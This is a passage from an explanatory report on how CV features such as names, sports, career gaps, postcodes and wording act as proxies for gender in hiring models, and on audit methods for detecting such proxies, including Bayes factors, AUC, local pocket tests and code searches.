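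Better software can fix the spacing problem, but it cannot recover the information lost when Chinese names are written in Pinyin, the standard spelling in Roman letters. Pinyin does not show which characters the parents chose, so many different names look the same. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested 10,000 Pinyin names for which they knew the share of bearers who were women, deliberately including many ambiguous names. Guessing each name's more common gender would be right 79.7% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible from these names alone.

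Large language models had the same limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no label for 72% of the names, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave none for 92%. Both were more accurate than Genderize on the names they did label, but partly because those names were easier. On the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize labelled, the two matched the majority gender equally often. Gemini was still about seven percentage points more accurate than Genderize on the names both labelled.

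A hiring model that uses names would therefore infer gender much more accurately for some nationalities than for others. If past employers had penalised women, the multiplication rule from the rugby example implies that the model would pass on more of that penalty to a woman called Alexandra than to a woman whose gender it could not infer from her name.

### Sports and schools

American school sports provide good figures because the NFHS, the national federation that oversees them, counts participants by sport and sex every year. According to NFHS's *High School Sports Participation Increases for 5th Consecutive Year* (2026), 1,076,907 boys and 4,334 girls played tackle football in 2025–26, a ratio of about 250 to 1. Another 102,360 girls played flag football, a version without tackling. If everyone in these groups wrote just "football" on a CV, the ratio of boys to girls among them would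 be about 10 to 1.

Most sports reveal much less. On3's *Records set for high school sports participation from 2024-25* lists 300,214 boys and some 74,000 girls in wrestling. Volleyball had 492,799 girls and was not among the boys' ten most popular sports, so fewer than 119,102 boys played it. In soccer and athletics, one gender outnumbers the other by a factor of only about 1.2. According to NFHS's *The National Picture*, the survey counts entries, so a student who plays two sports appears twice. This affects the totals more than the comparison between boys and girls within one sport.

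Hobbies outside school lack comparable statistics, though Parasurama names dancing and ballet as typical of women's CVs in his data.

A single-sex school or college can have a higher factor than any sport, but few applicants attended one. If 2% of female applicants and no male applicants went to a women's college, the college's name identifies those women but gives almost no information about the other 98%.

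### Field of study and occupation

A subject's Bayes factor depends on the share of men among all graduates as well as among the subject's own. Suppose that men make up 80% of a university's computing graduates but only 40% of its graduates overall. Computing then has four male graduates for every female one, but it is six times as common among men as among women because the university has fewer male graduates than female ones.

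The same adjustment matters for occupations. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 6.9 million CVs that Chinese applicants posted on recruitment websites in 2014 and 2015. Men wrote 56% of them. An occupation in which 60% of these applicants were men would have a factor of only 1.2, while one in which 60% were women would have a factor of 1.9.

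Many occupations were far more lopsided than that. Very few electric power technicians were women, and very few nurses were men. More than twice as many occupations were at least 60% male as were at least 60% female. A job title can therefore indicate gender strongly or not at all, and a single figure for "occupation" would hide this variation.

### Career gaps and shorter hours

Long breaks to look after children are among the strongest clues to gender in an employment history. Eurostat's *Reconciliation of work and family life* reports on a 2018 survey of people aged 18 to 64 in the 28 countries then in the EU. Among those who had ever had a job, a third of the women had stopped work for more than six months to care for children, compared with 1.3% of the men. The lack of such a break is a much weaker clue, because it was only 1.5 times as common among men (99%) as among women (two-thirds).

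How strongly parental leave reveals gender depends on the length and type of leave. *Module on conciliation between working life and family life* (2026), from Spain's statistics office, INE, covers people aged 18 to 54 who had raised a child. In 2025, 56% of the men and 49% of the women had taken only the leave directly after a birth, so taking only this leave pointed very slightly to men. Taking a further leave of absence pointed clearly to women, since 6.8% of women and 0.8% of men had taken both. The Brussels Times' *Mothers still take most parental leave in Belgium* reports that women made up 61% of the more than 100,000 people who took parental leave there in 2025, and that mothers were more likely than fathers to take it full-time or half-time.

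Some parents shorten their hours instead. Among employed people in Spain who cared for a relative or child, 8.3% of women and 0.8% of men had cut their hours as their main adjustment. In the EU survey, the figures for employed parents were 18% and 3%. Part-time work in general is probably a weaker clue to gender, because people also work part-time while studying or when they cannot find a full-time job.

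A gap on a CV often comes with no explanation, which also makes it weaker evidence of gender. Suppose that 10% of women and 10% of men have a gap of more than six months for another reason, such as illness or unemployment, independently of any gap for childcare. About 40% of the women and 11% of the men would then have a long gap for either reason. Women would be about 3.6 times as likely as men to have one, compared with about 25 times for childcare gaps alone. Explaining the gap as time with a young child restores most of the information about gender.

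Whether she also gains anything depends on how the screening system counts experience. In *Ethical Implications of AI Bias as a Result of Workforce Gender Imbalance*, Cheong, Lederman and colleagues describe a prototype they built at the University of Melbourne. It weighted the months an applicant had spent in each previous job by that job's similarity to the advertised one. A year between jobs adds no months to such a score, even if the applicant explains it, so the program can put mothers at a disadvantage without any rule about gaps. An applicant who kept her job during her leave could avoid the loss by listing the job's start and end dates as usual, but one who resigned could not.

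A system can also learn from people how to treat career gaps. Cheong and colleagues asked 40 graduate students with hiring experience to rank real CVs, and used the rankings to build their algorithms. Some panellists saw frequent job changes as a sign of versatility, while others saw a lack of persistence. The researchers warned that such disagreements could introduce gender bias, because women often have gaps for child-rearing. This explains how a model might come to penalise mothers, but measuring the penalty would require comparing otherwise identical CVs with no gap, an unexplained gap and a gap for parental leave.

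### Postcodes

A postcode is a standard example of a proxy for race, but it is usually a poor one for gender, because most women and men live in the same neighbourhoods and often in the same households. Pipal and colleagues also tested software that guesses the race of voters in North Carolina. One tool was right for 63.5% of them when it had only their surnames, 70.7% when it also had the county and 74.1% when it had the census tract, a small area within the county. None of the gender tools in the study used a home address.

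The 2021 census of England and Wales counted 51 women for every 49 men. Relative to that ratio, a neighbourhood where 55% of residents are women has a factor of less than 1.2. Very small areas will vary more by chance. A postcode with 40 adults could easily have 23 women and 17 men, a factor of about 1.3. But a model with only one or two applicants from each postcode cannot reliably learn this.

The exceptions are places that house mostly one gender, such as barracks, prisons and single-sex halls of residence. An address where 90% of residents are men has a factor of about 9, close to the factor for rugby.

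Location can also help indirectly by making another feature easier to interpret. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, and it was the name that Genderize most often got wrong when VanHelene and colleagues gave the tool no country. Adding the country reduced Genderize's wrong answers from 2.6% to 2.1%, but the tool left more names unclassified and its overall accuracy fell slightly.

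Women in Parasurama's data were much less likely than men to put an address on their CVs, which suggests that an auditor should check whether an address is there at all.

### How women and men write their own CVs

Applicants' writing can still reveal their gender after names and other obvious clues are removed. Qu and colleagues trained a language model to predict gender from the passage in which applicants summarised their work experience. It was right 80% of the time on a set with equal numbers of women and men. If it made mistakes equally often for both, its prediction has a factor of 4, meaning that it predicts "woman" four times as often for women as for men, and the reverse for "man".

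Part of the model's accuracy came from differences in the jobs women and men had done. When the researchers matched the two groups by occupation, degree and age, accuracy fell to 72%, or about 2.6 correct predictions for every wrong one. Almost three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing remained, so women and men in the same occupations still described their work differently.

Each difference was modest. Men wrote longer summaries and referred more often to places and quantities. Women wrote sentences about 8% longer and used more verbs and a wider range of words. Qu and colleagues also list words that lie close to "woman" or "man" in their language model, such as "art" and "infant" for women and "car" for men. These lists are weaker evidence about CVs, because the model was first trained on a large body of general text and may have learned the associations there.

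Gender was harder to predict for applicants with higher degrees. It was easiest to predict from social media posts, harder from CVs, and harder still from scientific abstracts. Qu and colleagues think formal writing conventions blur the differences between women's and men's writing. That is plausible, but they had to infer the abstract writers' gender from names, and any mistakes would also have lowered the measured accuracy.

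Studies of English-language CVs have concentrated on how forcefully people present themselves. Yang, Njoto and colleagues, in *Professional Presentation and Projected Power*, collected 1,800 American CVs from 16 occupations and found that women used more verbs that convey low power. Parasurama found that men used more "agentic" words, which present the writer as someone who acts and achieves, while women used more emotional ones, such as "warmly" and "closely". However, University of Surrey's *How do researchers write narrative CVs?* found that in a sample of academics who wrote about their careers in prose, women tended to use more agentic language than men. A list of "masculine" words drawn up from technology CVs could therefore indicate the wrong gender when applied to academics' CVs.

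### Why weak features matter together

Weak features can reveal gender when combined, and a CV may contain hundreds with a factor of only 1.2. For example, a word that appears on 50% of men's CVs and 40% of women's separates the genders with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. If such words occur independently of each other within each gender, ten of them together give an AUC of about 0.67, and a hundred give about 0.92. A search for individual proxies would miss all hundred.

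Real words carry overlapping information about gender, so a hundred of them will reveal less than this. In the Chinese CVs, which are a more realistic guide, the combined wording still predicted gender correctly four times out of five.

### Why the same feature can be strong or weak

A feature's Bayes factor depends on the population. In Estonia, 68% of women and 2% of men had taken a long childcare break by 2018, a factor of about 34. In Sweden, 12.5% of men had taken one, so the factor could be at most 8, even if every woman had too. Women made up 97% of Czech parents who cut their working hours to look after children, but only 58% of Finnish ones. Differences within a country can also be large. School wrestling has a factor of 4 across the United States, but Western Iowa Today lists 7,075 boys and 3,468 girls as wrestlers in Iowa in 2025–26, a factor of about 2.

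Factors also change over time. When the NFHS began its survey in 1971, it counted 3.6 million boys and 294,015 girls, so taking part in school sport had a factor of about 12, compared with 1.3 now. The number of girls who wrestle almost tripled between 2021–22 and 2025–26. Names change more slowly. *The landscape of biomedical research* gives the example of Leslie, a man's name in the early twentieth century that later became mainly a woman's. A model that also has the applicant's age can account for this.

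How strongly a feature reveals gender also depends on the job, because the job determines who applies. A computing degree may be six times as common among a university's male graduates as among its female graduates. But if a software company accepts applications only from people with that degree, every applicant has it, so it doesn't help predict which applicants are men.

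## Measuring how much gender information the data carry

A Bayes factor of 10 for playing rugby describes only the applicants who play, and most do not. An auditor needs a measure that covers all applicants to find out how well rugby separates men from women, and one that combines many features to find out how much a whole CV reveals. All these measures require a record of each person's gender, which the auditor keeps apart from the data the hiring model receives.

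### Measuring a single feature

Of the 220 rugby players, 200 are men, a share of 0.909. Not playing rugby is much weaker evidence of gender. The share of non-players is 0.96 among women and 0.60 among men, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.6 in favour of women.

The correlation between rugby and gender takes both groups into account. With equal numbers of men and women, it is the difference between the two playing rates, multiplied by 0.5 and divided by a term that depends on how many people play overall (here 22%):

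(0.40 − 0.04) × 0.5 / √(0.22 × 0.78) = 0.43

Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about gender disappears once the auditor knows whether a person plays:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about a person's gender before we know whether they play rugby. Here it is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. Once we know, 0.44 bits of uncertainty remain for a player and 0.96 bits for a non-player. The average, weighted by the share of people in each group, is 0.85 bits, so knowing whether someone plays rugby provides 0.15 bits of information about their gender.

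Balanced accuracy measures how well someone could guess gender from the feature. The best rule is to guess "man" for players and "woman" for everyone else. This is right for 40% of the men and 96% of the women, which average to a balanced accuracy of 68%. Ordinary accuracy is less useful because if 90% of applicants are men, always guessing "man" will be right 90% of the time.

The AUC counts a tie between a man and a woman as half. For rugby, the AUC is 0.40 × 0.96 (the pairs in which only the man plays) plus half of 0.592 (the ties), which also comes to 0.68. The two measures always agree for a feature with only two values.

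| Measure | No information | Rugby | Perfect separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor | 1 | 10 | Infinite |
| Share of men among players | 0.5 | 0.909 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.15 bits | 1 bit |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.68 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.68 | 1 |

The correlation is directly linked to the harm because its square, 0.189, is the share of the gap in the labels that carried over to the scores, so a 20-point gap in the labels became a 3.8-point gap in the scores.

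Some of these measures also depend on the ratio of men to women among applicants. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and each group plays rugby at the same rate as before. The Bayes factor, balanced accuracy and AUC stay the same, but the share of men among players rises to 0.989 and the correlation falls to 0.22. An auditor who compares two companies by correlation could therefore conclude that rugby reveals less about gender at the company with more male applicants, even if the companies differ only in their mix of applicants.

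Units can also mislead. Weerts and colleagues found an association of 0.27 between sex and relationship to the householder in the Adult census data. This is mutual information calculated with natural logarithms, equal to 0.39 bits. Total uncertainty about sex in that dataset is 0.92 bits, so knowing a person's relationship to the householder removes over 40% of it.

### Predicting gender from all the features

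The most direct way to measure how much gender information a combination of features carries is to train a classifier to predict gender from those features. If the classifier predicts gender well, the features contain gender information, even if no one can identify the proxy.

With five independent features like rugby, the best rule is to guess "man" for anyone who has at least one of them. This is right for 92% of the men and 82% of the women, so balanced accuracy rises from 68% with one feature to 87% with five. The AUC, which also uses the number of features each person has, rises to 0.93.

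Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed this audit for cases where the auditor has the data but cannot see the company's model. They measured the classifier by its balanced error rate, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy:

BER = (share of men labelled women + share of women labelled men) / 2

The rate is 0.32 for rugby and 0.13 for the five features together. A classifier that guesses has a rate of 0.5.

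Feldman and colleagues connected this rate to the "80% rule", a guideline that American regulators use to spot disparate impact. A company breaks the rule if it selects women at less than 80% of the rate for men. A company exactly at the limit that selects a share β of the women selects 1.25β of the men. Someone who saw only its decisions could guess "man" for everyone selected and "woman" for everyone rejected. They would be wrong about β of the women and 1 − 1.25β of the men, a balanced error rate of ½ − β/8. If no classifier can predict gender from the features with an error that low, then no model that uses the same features and selects that share of women can break the rule.

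For a company that wants to interview half the women, the limit is 0.4375. The error rate for rugby is 0.32, which is below the limit, so the audit cannot rule out a breach. For example, a breach would occur if the company interviewed every player and a random 48% of the non-players. It would then interview 50% of the women and 69% of the men, a ratio of 0.73.

The guarantee is weak when a company selects very few people. If it interviews five of the 500 men and none of the women, a person who guesses gender from its decisions will have an error rate of 0.495, barely better than chance, even though the company has excluded all the women. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves more generally that an error rate of one half is compatible with any degree of disparate impact.

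The guarantee also assumes the best possible classifier, but an auditor has only the ones they have tried. Feldman and colleagues tested three types on three datasets, including Adult with gender as the protected attribute. When the data passed the audit, the models trained on them almost always complied with the 80% rule, and the few exceptions were close to the limit. They also found that a better classifier is a more sensitive detector. A high score is therefore good evidence that the data reveal gender, but a low score may only mean that the classifier was weak, such as one that cannot combine the office with the code in the "Mr" and "Ms" example.

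Ceccon and colleagues use the same audit but report the AUC. To check that the AUC responds to proxies and not to other problems, they added to their datasets an artificial feature made from the protected attribute plus random noise. As they reduced the noise, the AUC rose, while their measures of underrepresentation and biased labels hardly changed.

### Pockets that averages miss

Balanced accuracy and AUC average over everybody, so they can be close to chance even when a feature identifies a few people with certainty. If only 2% of the women in a dataset attended a women's college, guessing "woman" for its graduates and "man" for everyone else gives a balanced accuracy of 51%, when chance is 50%. But a model that gives the college's graduates lower scores penalizes only women.

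Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for such pockets. The auditor divides a feature into regions, which may be single categories (such as "wife") or ranges of a number (such as each tenth of the applicants by years of experience). The auditor then finds the region with the highest share of the group in question and compares that share with a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

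Here π is the group's share of the whole dataset, B is the Bayes factor that the auditor requires, and T is the group's share in a region whose Bayes factor is exactly B. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that a person belongs to the group by the Bayes factor.

Men make up half the applicants in the rugby example, so at B = 19 the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. The highest share of men is 0.909, among players, so the test does not flag rugby. At B = 3, the threshold is 0.75 and the test flags it.

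Sharma's threshold requires the same Bayes factor for men and women. A fixed cut-off would be simpler, but it would require different factors whenever the numbers of men and women differ. For example, if 80% of applicants are men, a rule that flags any region where 95% of applicants are the same gender requires a Bayes factor of 4.75 for men and 76 for women.

Sharma tried the test on 10,000 artificial records, 20% of them from the protected group, with B set at 19 and a threshold of 0.826. In one numeric feature, the group was much more common in a pocket near the middle that covered a tenth of the records. Even when the pocket's true Bayes factor was 100, the feature had an AUC of only 0.52 and a correlation of only 0.02. The local test detected the pocket, with a highest estimated share of 0.91. When the true factor was exactly 19, the test's average estimate was slightly too low, at 0.78,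 just below the threshold.

The AUC looks worse in this comparison than it needs to because Sharma ranked people by the raw value of the feature, which cannot pick out a range in the middle. A decision tree could, and would reach an AUC of about 0.74 when the factor is 100. The result for rare values is more convincing. For a value that only 1% of the records had, Sharma's AUC was 0.51, and no classifier could have done much better, because most members of the group did not have that value.

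The test also worked on the Adult data, where it flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. It also flagged a less obvious proxy for women, private household service, because 94% of the 242 people in that occupation were women, above the 90% threshold. The occupation's AUC was 0.50, because only about 1.4% of the women in the data worked in it.

Sharma works for Upstart, an American company that runs a lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, which include a way of altering the features that the test flags. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic on the public data, but Upstart's commercial interest is a reason for others to test the method before a regulator relies on it.

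A more important limit is that the test examines one feature at a time. The highest share of men for each of the five features like rugby is 90.9%, so all five pass at B = 19. Yet 96% of the applicants who have exactly two of these features are men, which is above the threshold. An auditor could catch this by training a gender classifier on all the features and then applying the local test to its scores, as if they were another feature. Weerts and colleagues suggest searching for subgroups in which a feature is unusually revealing of gender. The number of possible subgroups grows so quickly with the number of features that the auditor usually has to rely on shortcuts and may miss some revealing subgroups.

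### Choosing a threshold

None of these measures has a natural threshold separating an acceptable feature from a proxy. Ceccon and colleagues offer no thresholds and recommend their measures for comparing datasets. Sharma uses B = 19 only as an illustration and B = 3 as a conventional minimum for evidence worth reporting.

The choice of B greatly affects which categories the test flags. In the Adult data, 89% of the people married to a civilian spouse were men, which gives a Bayes factor of about 4. The test flags this category at B = 3 but not at B = 19. The same is true of the relationship category "unmarried", with a Bayes factor of about 6.6 in favour of women.

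In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) drew on 35 interviews to describe how American lenders deal with such questions. Sharma reports that they found lenders often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables" and that regulators had given lenders no concrete metrics.

Colorado's draft rules for insurers instead set a limit on differences in outcomes. Insurers must test individual variables if a difference in approvals or premiums is statistically significant and exceeds a set size, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026). *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that, in those tests, the draft treats any variable as suspect if its weight changes when the protected attribute is added to the model.

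Sharma suggests that companies use the Bayes factors of features that everyone already accepts, such as credit scores in lending, as reference points. But a feature's Bayes factor does not show whether there is a good reason to use it. If a fire service accepts a strength test with a factor of 12 and sets its threshold above that, it will also allow a feature that records whether applicants play rugby, even if it has no good reason to use it.

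A company could instead start from the largest gap in scores it is willing to tolerate. If it suspects that past decisions favoured men by 20 points and wants its model to reproduce no more than 2 of them, the squared correlation between gender and the best prediction of it from all the features should be at most 0.1. The rugby feature alone exceeds this limit. The calculation is only as good as the estimate of the past bias, and few companies will know how large that bias was, but this method relates the threshold to the gap in scores.

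### Small samples and chance findings

The highest share in any region tends to overstate the true share, because choosing the highest favors regions where chance has raised it. Sharma therefore recommends comparing a cautious lower estimate with the threshold. If a region contains n people and s of them belong to the group, this estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters s + ½ and n − s + ½.

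For the 220 rugby players, 200 of them men, the lower estimate is 0.87, so the test still flags rugby at B = 3. If only 50 people had applied in the same proportions, 10 of the 11 rugby players would be men. The share of men would still be 0.909, but the lower estimate would be about 0.69, and the test would not flag rugby. Using the lower estimate also explains why Sharma gives "wife" a Bayes factor of 667 when the raw counts imply about 1,600.

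Even with a lower estimate, testing thousands of features can still produce false alarms. Suppose a set of CVs, half of them from women, contains 5,000 words that each appear on ten CVs and have nothing to do with gender. By chance, about 100 of these words will have at least nine of their ten CVs from one gender. The lower estimate rules out the words with nine, but about ten words will have all ten CVs from one gender, and the test will flag them at B = 3. The auditor can remove almost all these false alarms by retesting the flagged words on a fresh set of CVs.

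Very rare values are best left out of the test. All 23 people from Laos in the Adult data belong to the same racial category, and Weerts and colleagues warn that so few people provide only weak evidence of a link. Sharma excluded values with fewer than 30 records from the results.

A classifier that can use thousands of different words to predict gender may memorise the people it was trained on, so the auditor has to measure its accuracy on different people. Otherwise, even random data would seem to reveal gender.

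### Comparing people with the same qualifications

Some features carry information about gender only because they are more common among people with a qualification that more men than women have. Suppose 300 of the 500 men and 100 of the 500 women have an engineering degree. Design software appears on half the CVs of people with the degree and a tenth of the CVs of people without it, whatever their gender. Overall, 34% of the men and 18% of the women mention the software, a Bayes factor of 1.9. Among people with the degree, and among people without it, the factor is 1, so the software gives no further information about gender once the degree is known.

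An auditor can therefore calculate any of the measures separately for each group of people with the same qualifications and then average the results. If playing rugby had nothing to do with having the degree, the factor for rugby would still be 10 both among people with the degree and among those without it. Qu and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they matched Chinese applicants by occupation, degree and age.

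Whether a feature carries gender information is a separate question from whether it predicts the outcome. Sharma cites a definition by Federal Reserve researchers under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome entirely through its association with the group. Sharma's test leaves the outcome out, so the result for a feature stays the same whatever the model is meant to predict. The result therefore doesn't show whether a feature is relevant to the outcome, as a strength test might be, or irrelevant, as a hobby might be. Someone has to judge that separately.

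The auditor also has to decide which qualifications to hold equal. If managers gave women lower performance ratings out of prejudice, comparing only people with the same rating would hide part of the problem. Dividing the applicants by many qualifications leaves few people in each group, which makes the estimates less reliable.

### When gender is guessed from first names

Many companies do not record applicants' gender, so auditors use software to guess it from first names. Suppose the software mislabels 5% of the men and 5% of the women, whether or not they play rugby. Of the 220 players, it will label 191 as men and 29 as women, and the measured Bayes factor for rugby will fall from 10 to 6.6. Even a feature that appeared only on men's CVs would have a measured factor of at most 19, because the software would label 5% of those men as women.

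Sharma corrects for the errors by lowering the threshold by the amount that they are expected to reduce the share. With 5% errors, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.905 at B = 19, and from 0.75 to 0.725 at B = 3. The share of apparent men among players is 0.868, between these two lowered thresholds, so the test gives the same results for rugby as it did with the true genders.

The correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the feature under test. This is often false when gender is inferred from names. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, found that Genderize mislabelled 43% of Chinese women in their survey of social scientists, compared with 13% of Chinese men. If 100 Chinese men and 100 Chinese women all listed Mandarin on their CVs, the software would, at those error rates, label 130 of them as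 men and 70 as women. An auditor would conclude that listing Mandarin is evidence of being a man, with a factor of nearly 1.9, even though equal numbers of men and women listed it.

The pattern varies by group. Women made up 76% of the Chinese scholars the software mislabelled but only 46% of the Japanese ones, so a single correction for the whole dataset will not work. The problem is worst when the feature being tested is the first name itself, because the auditor would be measuring how well names predict a label that came from names.

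*Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) also points out that name-based labels confuse the gender a name suggests with the gender of the person who has it. This matters a great deal if an auditor wants to know how a hiring model treats women, since some women have gender-neutral names such as Alex, but it matters less if the auditor wants to know how the model treats feminine names.

Auditors can raise the minimum confidence the software needs to assign a gender, but it then labels fewer people. In *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?* (2026), a study of 465,707 scientists, Genderize labelled 75% of them with a minimum of 90% and 62% with a minimum of 99%. Women made up about 21% of the labelled scientists at both thresholds. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show that the unlabelled scientists were similar to the rest.

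Missing labels can distort results as much as wrong ones. In tests by Pipal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled as female only 10% of the Chinese names that belonged mostly to women, and gave most of the rest no label. The same researchers measured how missing labels affect a comparison between groups when they asked the model to infer the race of American voters. It disproportionately left older Black voters unlabelled, and its labels made the age gap between White and Black voters look 6 years wider than the true gap of 4.3 years.

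Lockhart and colleagues suggest using the software's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels for overall estimates. A person called Leslie might count as 77% of a woman. This works well for counting how many women applied, but it can make comparisons between women and men less accurate. Pipal and colleagues compared the two approaches on the gap between White and Black voters' registration as Democrats. Yes-or-no labels understated the gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool, and probabilities by 58% to 81%. The reason also applies to gender. Each man called Leslie counts mostly toward the women's average, which pulls the two averages together. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that yes-or-no labels can also exaggerate a gap if the errors are related to the outcome.

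Finding out the true gender of a random sample is more reliable. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, tested this on the tax records of 3,271 people in Stockholm in 1920. Their classifier guessed gender correctly from first names 81% of the time, but it labelled a third of the women as men. Based on its guesses, women appeared to earn about 51% less than men, but the true figure was 56%.

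The researchers then looked up the true gender of 326 randomly chosen people, used this sample to estimate how far the guesses distorted the result, and corrected the estimate for everyone. The corrected gap was almost exactly right, and its margin of error was 36% narrower than if they had used the sample alone.

An employer could do something similar by asking a random tenth of its applicants for their gender. But the correction requires a random sample, and applicants may decline to answer. If women who fear discrimination are less likely to reply, the sample will itself be biased.

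## Measuring whether a model relies on that information

A feature can reveal gender without affecting a model's decisions. If the past employers in the rugby example had hired men and women at the same rate, 91% of players would still be men, but a model trained on those decisions would give rugby no weight. The AUC and the Bayes factor describe the data, so they would be the same for this model and the one that prefers rugby players. An auditor can tell the two models apart only by examining how their outputs depend on the feature.

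### Searching a model's code

Datta and colleagues treat a trained model as a program and search its inputs and intermediate steps for proxies. This can reveal a complex proxy, such as the title codes of the company with two offices. If the offices are numbered 0 and 1 and each uses its own number as the code for "Mr", a step that checks whether the title code matches the office number identifies every man.

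The search works as follows:

1. The algorithm lists the program's sub-expressions, which are the parts that produce a value of their own. In a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, these include each question and each branch.
2. It runs each sub-expression on a set of records and measures the association between the results and gender, using the two-way score from 0 to 1.
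3. It measures the sub-expression's influence by swapping in other people's values and counting how often the final decision changes.
4. It flags every sub-expression that exceeds the auditor's thresholds for both.
5. If a person judges a flagged use unacceptable, a second algorithm replaces part of the code with a constant, choosing the replacement that costs the least accuracy.

Comparing every pair of people in a large dataset would take too long, so the algorithm samples pairs. About 18,400 pairs are enough to estimate influence to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

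Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree that used the Adult census data to predict whether people had high incomes, as a bank might do before granting loans. The tree was not given gender. Its first question was about the person's relationship to the householder, which was strongly associated with gender and had a large influence on the result. The repair algorithm kept that question and replaced a later one, about education, with a constant. After that, the answer to the relationship question changed far fewer decisions.

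A second test used 125 Japanese credit applications. The dataset came with an expert's rules for granting credit, one of which rejects unemployed, unmarried women. A decision tree trained without gender first split applicants by whether they were jobless. This split had an association with gender of 0.020, compared with 0.005 for the tree's final decisions, so an auditor who looked only at the decisions would have seen a weaker link. Both figures are small, and a lender could reasonably argue that having a job affects whether people repay.

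The algorithm finds every sub-expression that exceeds both thresholds, but it can miss weak proxies scattered through the code that together have a large effect. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based purely on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four conditions they considered reasonable, so they based theirs on the code. Two programs that make identical decisions can therefore get different results, and a dishonest company could rewrite its model to pass. The method cannot handle large neural networks because the equivalent program would be too long to search.

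### Finding proxies in linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Even this simple kind of program is hard to search piece by piece, because a sum of 50 features contains over a quadrillion possible combinations. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, replaced the search with an optimisation problem. They define a component P of the model as any sum that includes some fraction of each weighted feature:

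P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

Here X is a feature, β is its weight in the model and α is the fraction included. A component's association is its squared correlation with gender. Its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output.

Rugby has an association of 0.189 by this measure. If a linear model gives equal weight to five independent clues like rugby, the component that contains all five has an association of 0.54.

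The optimiser chooses the fractions that give the greatest influence while keeping the association above the auditor's threshold. It runs once for components that rise with the protected attribute and once for components that fall as the attribute rises. If the most influential component is below the influence threshold, the model contains no proxy by this definition.

The exact problem is hard to solve reliably, so Yeom and colleagues also devised an easier version that overestimates influence. If it finds no proxy, the auditor can be sure that none exceeds the thresholds, but a positive result may be a false alarm.

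Their experiments mainly concerned race. The first used a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The researchers did not have the model, so they built a linear imitation of it from 290,085 records. The imitation explained about 80% of the variation in the scores. They searched it for proxies for race and gender. The gender proxies were weaker, and neither kind had much influence when the association threshold was above about 0.04.

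They also let an auditor exempt one feature whose use is justified, as a fire service might exempt a strength test. When they exempted gang membership in the Chicago model, no remaining component had an association with race above 0.033.

The second experiment used 90 variables, none of which measured race directly, to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities. The strongest association between a single variable and the communities' racial make-up was 0.73, while a combination of 58 variables reached 0.85. Exempting any one variable made little difference because others carried nearly the same information.

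Another component in that model had an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied 14.5 times as much as the final predictions, because other variables cancelled most of it out. Such a component does no harm if it is cancelled out for every person, since it then has no net effect on anyone's score. If the cancellation holds only on average, the component still harms some people, and comparing group averages will not reveal it.

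### Comparing coefficients with and without gender

Regulators have considered a simpler test, the comparison of regressions without and with the protected attribute. In the rugby example, adding gender to a regression of the past hiring decisions reduces rugby's coefficient from 10.5 percentage points to 0. The size of the change follows from a standard formula for omitted variables:

change = gender's coefficient in the second regression × difference in the share of men between players and non-players

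This is 20 × (0.909 − 0.385), or 10.5 points. A feature's coefficient therefore changes only if gender still helps predict the outcome and the feature is associated with gender.

Suppose the auditor uses the gender-blind model's own scores as the outcome instead of the past hiring decisions. Every player scores 58.2 and every non-player 47.7, whatever their gender, so rugby's coefficient is 10.5 in both regressions and gender's is 0. The test doesn't detect the proxy, even though the model learned to prefer rugby players only because most of them are men. An auditor who has the training labels can use the comparison to explain how a model came to rely on a feature, but one who has only the model's outputs can miss the proxy completely.

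An auditor can also overlook proxies that are correlated with each other. If the regression splits the 10.5 points between rugby as a hobby and membership of a rugby club, each coefficient may change too little for the auditor to notice. Comparing coefficients can entirely miss features that reveal gender only in combination. For example, the title code and the office number both have a coefficient of 0 before and after the auditor adds gender, but a decision tree could combine them to reproduce the whole 20-point gap.

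The test can also raise false alarms. For yes-or-no outcomes, auditors often use logistic regression, which works with odds. Suppose an insurer approves 80% of men who have a certain feature and 50% of men who lack it. For women, the rates are 50% and 20%. The feature multiplies the odds of approval by 4 within each gender. If there are as many women as men and the feature is equally common in both, the overall approval rates are 65% with the feature and 35% without it, and the odds differ by a factor of 3.4. Adding gender to the regression raises the factor to 4, even though the feature contains no information about gender.

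### The insurance rules in Colorado and New York

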